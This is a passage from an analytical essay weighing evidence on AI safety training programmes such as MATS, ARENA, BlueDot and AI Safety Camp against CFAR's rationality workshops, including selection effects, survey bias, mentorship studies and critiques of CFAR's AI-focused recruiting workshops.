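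| AI Safety Camp, rounds 4–6 | 101 participants, through their careers and publications | 21 had published on AI or AI safety for the first time since the camp | 8 people |
| ARENA, 2026 | All 26 people who finished, on the last day | 6 had full-time jobs in AI safety lined up | None of the 6 jobs |

CFAR's figure may be lower than those of MATS and BlueDot because of who attended. At most 4% of CFAR's alumni were doing alignment research in 2017, but its mainline workshop took people with all sorts of plans, whereas MATS takes people who have applied to do alignment research. The hypothetical workshop described earlier had no effect, yet it produced a similar gap just by attracting committed people.

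More than half of the MATS alumni did not answer, so the true share working on alignment could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the non-respondents did, to 90%, if all of them did. MATS openly acknowledges the role of selection. Its research phase lasts only ten weeks, and *Talent Needs* says that "identification does a lot of the heavy lifting", because choosing people who are already 90% of the way there is more reliable than training even a very fast learner from scratch.

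MATS also asked some of its scholars what they would otherwise have been doing. Of those in the winter 2023–24 round, who could give more than one answer, 24% said they might have done alignment research without a mentor and 21% said they might have worked at a technology company on something else. Mentoring is the main thing that changed for the first group, so their results would be the most relevant to the rival view, but MATS does not seem to have reported them separately.

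Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, thinks many MATS scholars had no good alternative. MATS was accepting about 15% of applicants when he wrote, and many of the people it rejected were very capable but could not find anything better. Without such programmes, he argues, junior researchers would get a grant, move to a city with a lot of alignment research and hope that a mentor answered their emails. His argument is plausible, but he is judging his own programme, and he says himself that an independent analysis would be better than an internal one.

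An outsider can check papers and jobs, which gives them a clear advantage over the personality scales in CFAR's studies, but they still don't measure how good the research is. The most common publication among MATS alumni was a LessWrong post, and only 8% of respondents said MATS had made their publication much better. Pressure to publish within ten weeks also gives a beginner a reason to choose a small, safe project, which might not do much for her research taste.

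### Skills and jobs at ARENA

ARENA comes closest to pure technical training. Its participants build a language model from scratch, study its internal workings, train agents by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), and design tests of what AI systems can do. They mostly work in pairs. ARENA had 571 applicants for about 30 places in 2026.

| Skill | Before (out of 10) | After |
|---|---|---|
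| Interpretability | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Testing language models | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| Building an agent with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method | 2.9 | 7.6 |

Participants rated themselves, but these gains are more believable than most self-ratings because someone who built such an agent during the course knows she can do it. Someone who reports that her emotions now help her more has nothing to check this against. ARENA already gives applicants a coding test, so it could easily confirm the gains by giving another at the end.

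The effect on careers is much less clear. ARENA reports that all six people with jobs had their offers before the course started, and that most of the eight people with offers after an earlier round also had them beforehand. The course might still have helped them do those jobs well. Two of the 2026 participants were in hiring processes that came about because they were at ARENA, and others may have found work later.

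On average, ARENA participants thought it would have taken them 9.6 weeks to learn the material alone, nearly twice as long as the course. One participant doubted that speed was the main benefit, saying the course "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". CFAR also tries to help people do what they already intend to do. ARENA does this by giving them a room, a timetable and a partner, and trigger-action plans might give someone studying alone some of the same help.

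### Reading groups and project teams

BlueDot's follow-up has the best coverage of the four, because its staff looked up everyone they had accepted instead of relying on people to reply. They found that 105 had started safety work since applying. Of these, 85 had already said they wanted a career in safety, and BlueDot claims only to have helped them get there sooner and do better work. The other 20 had shown no interest, and BlueDot judged that most would not be in the field without the course.

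The course cost £440 per student, or about £150,000 in all. If all 20 people entered AI safety because of it, that is about £7,500 per person. But BlueDot had no comparison group, and jobs in the field were multiplying at the time. Some of the 20 may have become interested in AI after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, as many other people did.

In any case, this is a weak argument for technical training or mentorship. The 2022 course was a fixed reading list and a few open-ended discussion questions. Its staff didn't know who was doing the reading and often didn't know who had turned up. If such a course brought nearly 20 people into the field, beginners may not need much technical training or mentorship to get started.

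AI Safety Camp is closer to an apprenticeship, and Arb Research tried several ways of estimating how many participants became researchers because of it.

| Method | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| First publication on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting work that grew out of the camp project | 21 of 101 (20.8%) |
| The same, leaving out anyone with earlier research experience in AI or a related field | 8 of 101 (7.9%) |
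| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal | 4 of 24 (16.7%) |
| The same, assuming it was pivotal for nobody who did not reply | 4 of 249 (1.6%) |

The highest of the four figures for this programme is thirteen times the lowest. Arb preferred the second, and was 70% confident that the true rate was between 5% and 10%. That estimate assumes that participants with research experience would have entered the field anyway and that the others would not, but an inexperienced person might have joined another programme instead. At the camp's proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 a year, with about 100 participants, each new researcher would cost between $6,000 and $60,000.

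Arb published its assumptions and listed the limits of its data, which makes its work more useful than most existing work on CFAR. The assessment was not fully independent, because the camp's organisers commissioned it and one of Arb's cofounders was a camp alumnus, whom Arb gives as an example of a typical new researcher. Sam Holton, who co-wrote the assessment, had expected nearly all participants to be heading into AI safety already, and was surprised to find clear cases of people who had changed direction.

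Of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, 139 had attended more than one fellowship, so the fellowships' totals have the same double counting as CFAR's.

### Mentors or peers?

When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, 72% said mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme or a significant portion of its value, and 82% said the same of the other scholars. The less helpful mentors tended to have little time or little mentoring experience.

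One alum thought the best part was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers", mostly from a mentor but also from other experienced people. Another got a better picture of the field from seminars, conversations and parties, and could not say who had taught them what. CFAR's alumni also had trouble separating what they got from the classes from what they got from the people around them.

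In a second survey, in the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them.

| How MATS helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
| More research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |

MATS writes in its commentary on this survey that alumni named connections and CVs more often than skills, but skill ranks first in its own table. The claim would be right if MATS meant all help with getting noticed, since CVs, connections and references add up to 75 mentions. Only 123 alumni took part. The programme had about 446 in January 2026, according to *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Kidd, so perhaps 28% replied. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer.

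The distinction matters because a programme can get people hired without making them better at research. If employers trust only a reference from someone they know, a capable stranger can't get a job, and ten weeks with a known mentor gets her that reference even if she learns nothing. The field still gains because it can now use her ability, but it would gain in the same way from a four-week work trial, which some of Teichman's interviewees suggested as a cheaper way to find good people.

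### Better evidence that mentors matter

Good mentors attract good students, so their students' success can't by itself show that the mentoring caused it. One of the best attempts to get around this problem uses the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and politically unwelcome professors from German universities, which began in 1933. Some mathematics departments lost several leading professors, while others lost none. In *Quality Matters* (2010), the economist Fabian Waldinger compared how doctoral students fared in the two kinds of department.

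These students did not choose to lose their professors, and the professors were not dismissed because their students were weak. After the dismissals, students in departments that lost eminent mathematicians became less likely to publish their dissertations in a leading journal and less likely to become full professors. Students in departments that kept their staff did not see the same decline.

This is much stronger evidence than any alumni survey, and it concerns mathematicians, who resemble the people MIRI used to recruit. But eminent professors also write references and know editors, so the students may have been harmed partly by losing connections rather than advice. A doctorate also takes years, and these students lost their department's best people, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of ten weeks with one mentor.

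Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) studied a much larger group in *Mentorship and Protégé Success in STEM Fields*. They compared scientists whose mentors later won major prizes with scientists whose mentors had similar records but did not win. Those whose mentors won were more likely to win prizes themselves. They had trained before their mentors won, so the prizes had not helped the mentors attract them. Future prizewinners might still have been better at spotting talented students, so this evidence is weaker than Waldinger's.

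They also found that students did best when they worked on their own topics and wrote only a small share of their papers with their mentor. So people may learn from a mentor how to do research rather than which topics to study. This lends some support to the claim that a mentor improves taste, and is a reason for caution about programmes in which beginners mostly carry out their mentor's agenda.

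### A trial that lost its participants

Nobody has run this kind of comparison on alignment training. The nearest attempts may be two studies of careers advice within effective altruism, which did more than CFAR or any of the four programmes has done. They had control groups and tested two different kinds of help, and the organisers registered their hypotheses in advance and published the data.

Many participants in both studies never completed the second survey, and more dropped out of the control groups than the treated groups. The people who remained in the two groups also differed in ways that the advice could not have caused. To see why this is serious, suppose the advice has no effect, and 20 of every 100 people find more valuable jobs with or without it.

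| Group | People with better jobs who reply | Others who reply | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people who received advice | 20 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| 100 people who did not | 10 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 10 of 50 (20%) |

Grateful people with good news are keener to reply, so useless advice appears to raise the success rate by 13 percentage points. Statisticians can limit this bias by discarding replies from the larger group until the response rates match, which here means discarding ten of the 60. If all ten had found better jobs, the success rate would fall to 20%, and if none had, it would rise to 40%. The effect could therefore be anything from zero to 20 percentage points, a range too wide to help a funder much.

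The studies also followed people up through LinkedIn profiles, which largely avoids this problem because nobody has to reply. BlueDot and Arb tracked people in a similar way, but without a control group.

Mentorship therefore has better causal evidence than applied rationality training, though most of that evidence comes from doctoral students in other fields. The figures from MATS, BlueDot, AI Safety Camp and ARENA don't show whether these programmes help more than CFAR's workshops, because selection could explain much of the difference. The programmes also differ greatly in length. Ten weeks at MATS has more than twelve times as many working days as a mainline CFAR workshop, so MATS could help each participant far more overall and still help less per day.

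### Doing both

CFAR's defenders can reply that researchers don't have to choose. Arb Research uses a simple model that supports this:

$$\text{field productivity} = \text{researchers} \times \text{effort} \times \text{productivity} \times \text{allocation}$$

Productivity here is the quality of the work a researcher does in a given time. Allocation is how well researchers are matched to projects, from 0 to 1. Recruiting people raises the number of researchers, equipping them mainly raises productivity, and directing them raises allocation. Arb counted only new researchers, partly because the other terms are hard to measure and partly because only the number of researchers can grow without limit.

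A term with a ceiling can still be the best one to improve if its current value is low. In a field of 100 researchers with an allocation of 0.5, raising allocation to 0.6 helps as much as hiring 20 more researchers. Because the terms multiply, better judgement about projects also matters more when there are more capable people, or AI agents, to work on them. Multiplying the terms is an assumption, but it is hard to see how skilful work could make up for a bad choice of projects.

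Nanda's advice for beginners combines rationality practice with mentorship and technical training. Besides finding a mentor, he tells them to write down predictions before they start a project, keep a research log, and afterwards work out whether they were wrong through bad luck, poor execution or poor judgement. In an earlier part of *My Research Process*, he writes that many biases get in the way of finding the truth, and that having too little scepticism "just feels like doing research." A CFAR instructor could give the same warning, but Nanda's students practise on their own experiments. For technical skills, he recommends ARENA's curriculum in *How I Think About My Research Process*.

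MATS's experience suggests that scholars in a research programme would not welcome separate classes in thinking. When MATS made seminars and discussion groups compulsory, scholars got less out of them than later scholars did when attendance was optional. Attendance at the optional ones was highest at the start and fell as scholars became absorbed in their projects. *Talent Needs* describes another approach, in which research managers meet scholars to help with their projects and careers. A manager who asks a scholar what result would make her drop her project is teaching her something like a CFAR technique when she needs it.

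The MIRI Summer Fellows Program was probably the fullest combination of rationality training and technical mentorship so far. Of the five MIRI researchers in CFAR's case studies, the two who went through the program reported the most varied benefits to their research, though the classes or the mentors alone might have helped them as much. They also learned MIRI's view of which problems mattered, and MIRI's leaders later lost confidence in the work on those problems.

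## What do critics and CFAR's own teachers say went wrong?

When CFAR announced in December 2016 that it would concentrate on AI safety, several readers who already thought AI safety was very important asked it not to. They worried about the teaching, because an organisation that hopes to send people into one field has a reason to prefer lessons that lead them there, whether or not those lessons help them think.

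### The objection in 2016

The lawyer who had attended an early camp explained this most fully, in the comments on *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*. CFAR's methods were young and still changing. If its staff mostly taught people who worked on AI risk and spent their evenings with friends who also put AI risk first, they would be tempted, even without any dishonesty, to discover, promote and discuss only the methods of reasoning that supported that priority. The lawyer also thought CFAR would miss techniques that only people who think differently would invent. And if the best experts in the field came to see CFAR as a source of wisdom, few of them would be able to tell it that it was failing.

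The lawyer was happy for CFAR to run some courses for AI researchers but objected to it running only those. In the lawyer's view, CFAR would gain less by going from two such courses a quarter to four than it would lose by no longer hearing from anyone else. A supporter replied that the number of courses was irrelevant, because if everyone at CFAR knows that their colleagues are all committed to AI safety, they can make plans that rely on each other. That is a good argument for a campaign but a weaker one for a school, since people who can count on each other's conclusions have less reason to check them.

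CFAR risked losing some of the people most likely to disagree with it. One alum, commenting on Salamon's announcement, said they had been willing to attend a workshop that May partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, or at least pretended to be. The alum doubted much of MIRI's work but was open to being convinced. Another reader wanted two organisations, one for rationality in general and one for thinking about AI, just as Open Philanthropy had split off from GiveWell.

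Salamon guessed there was not enough money or staff for two. She said the general workshops would continue, partly because an independent community of people trying different things improved the techniques, and partly because CFAR needed the income. Julia Galef, one of CFAR's founders, would also start a small project under CFAR, with no position on AI, to help people in technology and universities practise double crux with effective altruists. Salamon admitted she had "goofed" with Galef and Valentine Smith, who had joined in 2012 to build an organisation not committed to any cause. She attributed this to poor planning rather than deceit.

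Her main answer was the promise to give participants all the information they would want. A reader explained it with an example in which Bob, a libertarian, asks Alice, a social democrat, about some government policy. Alice could tell him whatever supports her own view, everything relevant she knows, or whatever someone with his preconceptions would find credible. On this reading, CFAR was promising the second or even the third.

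But a good salesman also tells people what they will find credible. The promise is only useful if Alice includes the facts that hurt her case, and it is hard for her to notice when she has left one out. This proved hard in practice at CFAR's later AI-focused workshops.

### A workshop that was also a job interview

AIRCS, the workshop series for computer scientists that CFAR and MIRI ran together, was both a course and a way for MIRI to recruit. One participant, a researcher in logic and automata theory, was applying for a MIRI internship. After an online quiz, two hour-long calls and a paid two-day programming task, MIRI wanted to meet him at a workshop before deciding. He later published a long, mostly friendly account of the workshop.

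Participants learned techniques such as double crux and Focusing by applying them to a real problem, either about AI or from their own lives. He chose his own life, where one of his biggest problems was that he needed a salary. The person teaching him to solve that problem might also have a say in whether MIRI hired him. Participants also did "circles", a group exercise in which people try to put their feelings into words. He felt that the staff were asking him to be as honest as possible while MIRI was considering whether to hire him. On the last day he filled in a feedback form about the event, which for him was part of an interview whose result he did not yet know. MIRI turned him down half a week later.

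He also wrote about what he had kept to himself. In one session, the speaker compared the computing power of brains and computers, used the comparison to suggest when machines might be able to simulate a human or all of evolution, and asked what was wrong with the argument. The participant thought nearly everything was wrong with it. He believed that programs don't work by default, and that having enough computing power for a simulation doesn't mean anyone knows how to build it. He gave a narrower answer, partly because his real objection was hard to put into words and partly because it probably wouldn't have helped him get the job. He also wanted to know why MIRI was hiring developers at all, but decided that asking would be in bad taste.

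The recruiter confirmed that the workshop had decided the matter. Before it, he had guessed that the applicant knew too little about AI safety to be a good fit straight away, but thought him clever enough to be worth taking a chance on. At the workshop, he concluded that his guess was right. He considered this reasonable, though he agreed that combining an interview with a course was awkward and said he wished he knew how to do it better. He believed that he had warned the applicant, who did not remember a warning and said it would have helped to hear about the guess beforehand.

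Salamon replied that AIRCS was only partly a recruiting programme for MIRI, and that she hoped participants would go into a range of AI safety careers. She tried to answer people's questions and arguments without worrying about which way the conversation would move them. The staff kept making small adjustments in response to complaints like his, though she called this process slow.

Some of what he described counts against the charge of pressure. In one exercise, Salamon had participants list reasons why thinking about AI risk might be a bad idea. He also believed there was a rule against giving people details about the risk unless they asked. Salamon said this was only her own habit, with exceptions, but either would be odd if she were trying to win as many converts as possible.

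Double crux may even have helped him. Just after the class on it, he argued with staff about how soon advanced AI would arrive, and realised that much of their disagreement came from his far greater pessimism about the future of scientific research. Neither side changed its mind, and he was not sure whether the class had helped him find the source of the disagreement.

This is one person's account, and his position was unusual because many participants were not applying for anything. Another person from the workshop corrected his summary of a talk, and he admitted misremembering several things. One reader familiar with such events thought most people enjoyed them much more than he had. Another reader said he had attended the same workshop and left equally confused, but Salamon pointed out that this reader had attended the one-off course for machine learning researchers in September 2016.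 His confusion is therefore evidence about an earlier and somewhat different programme, though Salamon conceded that all the workshops might look alike from a distance.

The best evidence for the charge came from Salamon herself. In *Comment reply* (2022), a retrospective on why CFAR had not got further, she wrote that she had tried to make the AIRCS workshops impressive. MIRI was keeping some of its research secret, so participants could not judge it, and she wanted them to judge the quality of the staff's thinking instead. She therefore avoided asking ignorant questions about neural networks. She often kept her opinions on alignment to herself if they might look stupid, or if they went against MIRI's views and seemed likely to be wrong. She also chose classes partly to make the staff look competent.

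So an applicant was hiding his objections from the staff, and one of the main teachers was hiding her ignorance from participants. Both wanted to make a good impression on people who might soon be colleagues. Salamon called this sort of minor deceptiveness normal, and it is. Most job interviews involve more of it. But it is a bigger problem at workshops meant to teach people to reason together honestly.

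An organisation can still teach and recruit at once, as MATS does. But MATS mentors mostly judge research, which doesn't suffer when a scholar wants to impress them, while an exercise in candour does little for someone who is trying to impress. MIRI could have avoided much of the trouble by finishing its assessment before the workshop started, or by promising not to judge participants on anything they said in class.

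### Were people well directed?

Recruiting people under these conditions would matter less if they had joined the right work. MIRI was mostly considering the engineers who came through AIRCS for research it did not describe in public. At the end of 2020, MIRI reported limited progress on the research directions it had begun in 2017 and said its research leaders were looking for more promising ones. Its leaders later lost hope that agent foundations would produce results in time, and turned to communication and policy.

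Whether the training directed people well therefore depends on one's view of the research.

| View of MIRI's research | What it implies about sending people there |
|---|---|
| It was valuable, and may still prove so | CFAR helped people choose well |
| It was a sensible bet at the time, and it failed | People chose reasonably and were unlucky |
| Other approaches were already more promising | CFAR helped send able people to the wrong place |
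| No technical research could have finished in time | The choice between research agendas hardly mattered |

MIRI's leaders now seem closest to the last view. Someone who works on language model safety may well hold the third, and a mathematician who admires logical induction may hold the first. They can't settle this disagreement by looking at what CFAR taught.

On the third view, a programme that trains people well can still do harm if it leads them to less valuable work. Suppose that training makes a researcher 10% more productive but also leads her to an agenda worth half as much as the one she would otherwise have chosen. She then achieves $1.1 \times 0.5 = 0.55$ of what she would have achieved without the training. The harm grows with the ability of the people the programme attracts.

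Training in judgement should help people choose well with the information they have, but a good choice can still turn out badly, so it would be unfair to judge a decision made in 2015 only by what people learned in 2024. This defence applies more to the early summer fellows than to people at AIRCS. Garrabrant had worked on MIRI's published problems before he joined and could judge them for himself, while an engineer considering secret research in 2019 had to decide largely on how clever the staff seemed.

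Salamon also says she received a lot of feedback about whether techniques made people seem likely to defer to MIRI, or to others she thought were on the right track. Such deference is risky even when the experts are good. Suppose nine researchers each have a 70% chance of judging an agenda correctly. If they judge independently and go with the majority, they will be right about 90% of the time. If eight of them defer to the ninth, they will be right 70% of the time, and they will be unanimous whether they are right or wrong.

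In 2016 Salamon wanted people to have more than copied opinions about AI, but she later said she had ended up rewarding signs that they had copied the right opinions.

### Claims of harm

In 2017, Jessica Taylor credited CFAR with making her more productive, but in October 2021 she argued on LessWrong that the environment around MIRI and CFAR had contributed to a psychotic break she had in 2017, a few months after leaving MIRI. She wrote about secrecy over research, and about living among people who thought that AI might soon destroy the world and that they were among the few who could prevent it.

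Readers disputed the cause. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who knew many of the people involved, thought a small circle of people critical of both organisations had probably played a larger part. Taylor and others contested his version. Some people who had worked at MIRI did not recognise the place Taylor described, while other people said parts of her account matched their own experience.

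Nobody can say what would have happened to Taylor in some other job. Her earlier estimate of what she had gained from CFAR is uncertain for the same reason. Anyone who gives weight to alumni reports of benefits should give similar weight to their reports of harm, and be equally careful about causes in both cases.

CFAR's own studies were poorly suited to finding rare harms. If a workshop seriously hurt one participant in fifty, the 2015 study of 135 people would include about three of them, too few to shift an average much. Those people might also be less likely to return a survey to the organisation they blamed.

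*Comment reply* describes a harm that Salamon thinks she helped to cause. She had developed internal double crux, and led many participants through a 90-minute conversation with themselves about whether AI risk was real. She also used it with a man she calls Bob, who had burnt out badly while working on AI safety. After the session, Bob happily reported that he no longer worried much about burning out again. He went back to the work and burnt out again about a year later.

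Salamon has several similar stories about other people and topics. She suspects that internal double crux often helped people convince themselves of what they wanted to believe for hidden reasons, because the articulate part of the mind won the argument even when it was wrong.

This may be because Salamon based the technique partly on how mathematicians read a textbook. A reader follows a proof, accepts that the theorem is true, finds that it still doesn't feel true, and questions herself until it does. This is safe in mathematics because the proof has already shown that the verbal side is right, so only the intuition needs to change. Bob had no proof that he could go back to work safely. His reluctance may have been based on better information than his verbal reasoning, and the exercise led him to abandon it.

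This also fits Garrabrant's good experience with the technique. He used it on a research question where he could check new ideas with mathematics, and he had no obvious stake in the answer. Bob, by contrast, was deciding whether to rejoin a cause that he and the person guiding him thought was vital.

Salamon had featured the technique prominently at AIRCS and the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, in significant part because it often seemed to persuade people to take AI risk seriously. That is nearly the failure the lawyer had predicted in 2016. At the time, she believed she was helping people think rather than persuading them, and she described it that way.

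She also describes a more general danger. Debugging treats a person's difficulties as problems that a skilled helper can fix. A community may come to believe that some members can fix other people's minds, and that anything that hinders the cause is probably a fault in someone's mind. People with power over others' jobs and friendships can then pressure them about their private feelings. AIRCS met two of these conditions, since participants discussed their personal problems with staff and some of the staff were hiring. The logician reported no such pressure and thought the staff cared about everyone's welfare.

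Salamon points out that techniques for changing one's mind are also hard to test on oneself, because the technique has changed the person judging the result. Several adults have told her that as children they decided never to get angry, so as not to be like an angry parent. She calls this a mistake and says they were dissociating from their anger. Many people came to her wanting to spend more hours a day on their current goals and to get rid of their slumps, but she came to think that a slump is often when people discover that their goals are wrong.

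### What CFAR's teachers blame

Salamon's main explanation is that CFAR rarely tested its techniques on anything outside itself. CFAR kept a class if the staff were convinced it was useful, students liked it and seemed changed by it, and the staff liked the change. It gave much less weight to whether the class helped anyone make lasting progress on a difficult problem in the world. She thinks many self-help movements since the 1960s have gone wrong in a similar way.

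Suppose instructors try out 40 exercises, of which 10 really improve people's reasoning, and keep the 20 that participants find most powerful. If powerful exercises are no more likely than others to improve reasoning, about 5 of the 20 will do so, which is the same share as before. If the instructors repeat this for years, their workshops will become more moving but no more useful to a researcher.

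Testing exercises on real problems would have been slow and often disappointing. Salamon describes how an instructor who wanted to do it would gradually drift towards quicker, more rewarding work. Participants' own goals also helped less than she had hoped. They wanted to do well in graduate school, speak better in public or get more done, and people can often feel they are making progress on such goals by managing how they appear to others and to themselves. She now thinks that the goal of doing good science keeps a person honest, while the goal of being known for it does so only partly.

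AI safety might have provided the missing test, because it was a real problem that she cared about intensely, but it took far too long to find out whether a technique had helped. She could see by the end of a workshop, however, whether people were impressed or were thinking of changing careers. The recruiting goal therefore competed with the teaching for time and also gave her plenty of quick feedback that didn't show whether the techniques worked.

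One exception was the programmes that supported MIRI's research, which Salamon found "sometimes pretty fruitful". She says that using Focusing for research was worth including partly because it had contributed to actual progress, which agrees with Taylor's 2017 account of using Focusing when she was stuck. If Salamon is right, CFAR learned most about what helps researchers when its staff were with them as they worked.

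She calls all this "personal guesswork", says that others at CFAR have different opinions, and did not consult most of them before writing. She was also explaining a disappointment after the fact. But her account fits the other evidence fairly well. The handbook's ratings relied heavily on participants' feedback, and the 2015 study found its largest gains in how people felt and worked but provided almost no evidence about how they reasoned. The account is also unflattering to Salamon, who had little to gain by inventing it.

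People who commented on *Comment reply* offered other explanations, and some rejected the premise. One who knew CFAR's European workshops thought CFAR had got quite far, and worried that readers would remember the post as "how CFAR failed". This commenter partly blamed the location, arguing that the Bay Area is very good at producing persuasive ideas and raising money for them, which may make it a bad place to work out how to think. The commenter added that AI safety gives even slower feedback than teaching rationality does.

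The same commenter praised CFAR for teaching a balanced set of skills, because correcting one bias can make a person worse off if another bias was cancelling it out. Suppose the doctoral student is considering a thesis chapter on alignment that would take ten weeks and is worth twelve weeks of effort to her. She underestimates the time by half, as people tend to, and also gives distant rewards half the weight they deserve.

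| | Time she expects | Value she sees | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| With both biases | 5 weeks | 6 weeks | Start it |
| After training in forecasting only | 10 weeks | 6 weeks | Drop it |
| After correcting both | 10 weeks | 12 weeks | Start it |

The training improves her forecasts but makes her decision worse. The forecasting lessons with the best experimental support could have this effect on some researchers, and a study that measured only the accuracy of their forecasts would make the training look successful.

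A former CFAR staff member stressed how ambitious the goal was. Perhaps few people had the right starting qualities, and nobody knew what those qualities were. Perhaps the training takes ten years to show results. That could be true, but for the first nine years nobody could tell such a programme from one that never worked. The former staff member also thought that participants disliked being graded, especially those who had grown up basing their self-worth on being clever.

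That may help explain why CFAR never built a good test of rationality. Another commenter recalled that many people had looked at the problem briefly, found it hard and moved on to something more promising. The commenter knew of no sustained attempt. Keith Stanovich, a psychologist who studies rational thinking, published relevant work in 2016, but the commenter guessed that almost nobody at CFAR had read it. An easier option would have been for participants to rate each other on qualities such as open-mindedness, as employees of the investment firm Bridgewater do, though the commenter acknowledged that people would then learn to seem open-minded.

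Others complained that CFAR had no explicit account of how its workshops would produce the results it wanted. One early instructor thought the workshops had come to sound like self-help for clever people. Participants had written months later to tell this instructor that a class had lifted their depression or ended their burnout. The instructor was glad, but thought that many other things can improve a person's life, while few people were trying to develop better ways of reasoning.

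In another discussion, a commenter said CFAR was generally good for people who attended but did "somewhat poorly on its main goals". The commenter added that if CFAR had mainly wanted to make people more satisfied with their lives, it should have offered online classes that helped a great many people slightly, instead of workshops that changed a few people a lot.

Salamon agreed that CFAR had achieved some good things. In the comments on *Comment reply*, she lists workshops where people often "wake up" and feel more able to reflect and choose, for about four days and to a lesser extent for several months. She also lists friendships and collaborations between people who would not otherwise have met, and five classes that she thinks help people think. The classes are goal factoring, double crux, Focusing, one on asking what you actually expect to see happen, and "focused grit", which means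 spending five full minutes trying to solve a problem before calling it impossible. She suspects that CFAR helped effective altruists keep caring about whether their beliefs were true, but she can't rule out that it had the opposite effect.

The list includes no alignment results. One teacher wrote it in reply to a comment to describe what they value, so the omission doesn't prove much. But the list is closer to what the alumni surveys and the 2015 study found than to what CFAR had hoped for in 2016.

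### Trying again

When Salamon wrote her retrospective, she and some colleagues had held one small experimental workshop and were about to hold another. They wanted participants to stay "outward-directed", that is, to investigate or build things instead of trying to install new habits in themselves. She did not report how the workshops turned out.

CFAR itself went back to running workshops. In autumn 2022, it held a series of four in the Czech Republic, its first mainline workshops since the pandemic lockdowns, and described them as somewhat experimental. After a gap of almost three years, a staff member noticed in summer 2025 that a summer camp in California was looking for people to run sessions, and the plan grew from a few classes into a small workshop. CFAR's *June 2025 Experimental Mini-Workshop* (2025) calls it interesting, fun and a good learning experience for the staff, who became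 keen to do more. CFAR then ran the pilot workshops of November 2025 and January 2026.

These reports describe how the workshops felt to the people running them, not whether participants reasoned better afterwards. They also come from the same kind of feedback that Salamon thought had led CFAR astray. The core of the curriculum has stayed the same, which is reasonable if the old classes worked and CFAR's mistake was to mix them with recruiting, but bringing the classes back does not help if the mistake was failing to test them on outside problems.

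People who attend still have to rely heavily on CFAR's old evidence. *My experience of the 2025 CFAR workshop* cites the 2015 study to support the argument that better tools for thinking would help for the rest of one's life, so the expected value of attending quickly becomes enormous. For example, a 1% gain over 40 years of 2,000 working hours each is worth 800 hours, far more than a workshop takes. But this calculation assumes that the gain is real, and it would also justify almost any course whose organisers claim a 1% gain, including several that contradict each other.

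In the discussion of that account, someone who had worked at CFAR in 2013 thought the new workshops put more emphasis on being receptive to the world. This person had judged the old ones by whether participants became more comfortable with uncertainty, more willing to try long shots that took little effort or money, and more able to live with conflicting impulses instead of reasoning their way to the "right" choice and forcing themselves to stick to it.

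Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, has gone furthest in designing training to address the missing feedback. In 2023 he proposed starting with exercises that have checkable answers and building the teaching around them. In one exercise, people work on a difficult physics puzzle until they are 95% sure of their answer, then check it. Afterwards they work out which steps helped, which wasted time, and how they could have found the answer sooner. Arnold hoped this would especially help alignment researchers, who have to make progress on confusing problems without an answer to look up.

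This exercise responds directly to Salamon's complaint, because participants can't talk themselves into having solved the puzzle and instructors can quickly see whether a new lesson helps. It also combines calibration practice with something like a research problem, so the skills don't have to transfer as far to research as those practiced on a list of personal bugs.

But Arnold's training still depends on transfer from puzzles to research. People who practise physics puzzles will presumably get better at them, but research on cognitive training suggests that they may not get better at much else. A puzzle in a book also has an answer, contains the information needed to find it, and is worth solving only because someone has set it. Researchers often have to find out whether a question has an answer, whether they have enough information to find it, and whether it is worth pursuing. So far,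 Arnold has mainly reported his own progress and participants' impressions. He could learn more by giving trained and untrained people a research question that someone else has already answered, such as in an unpublished result from another laboratory, and comparing how far they get.
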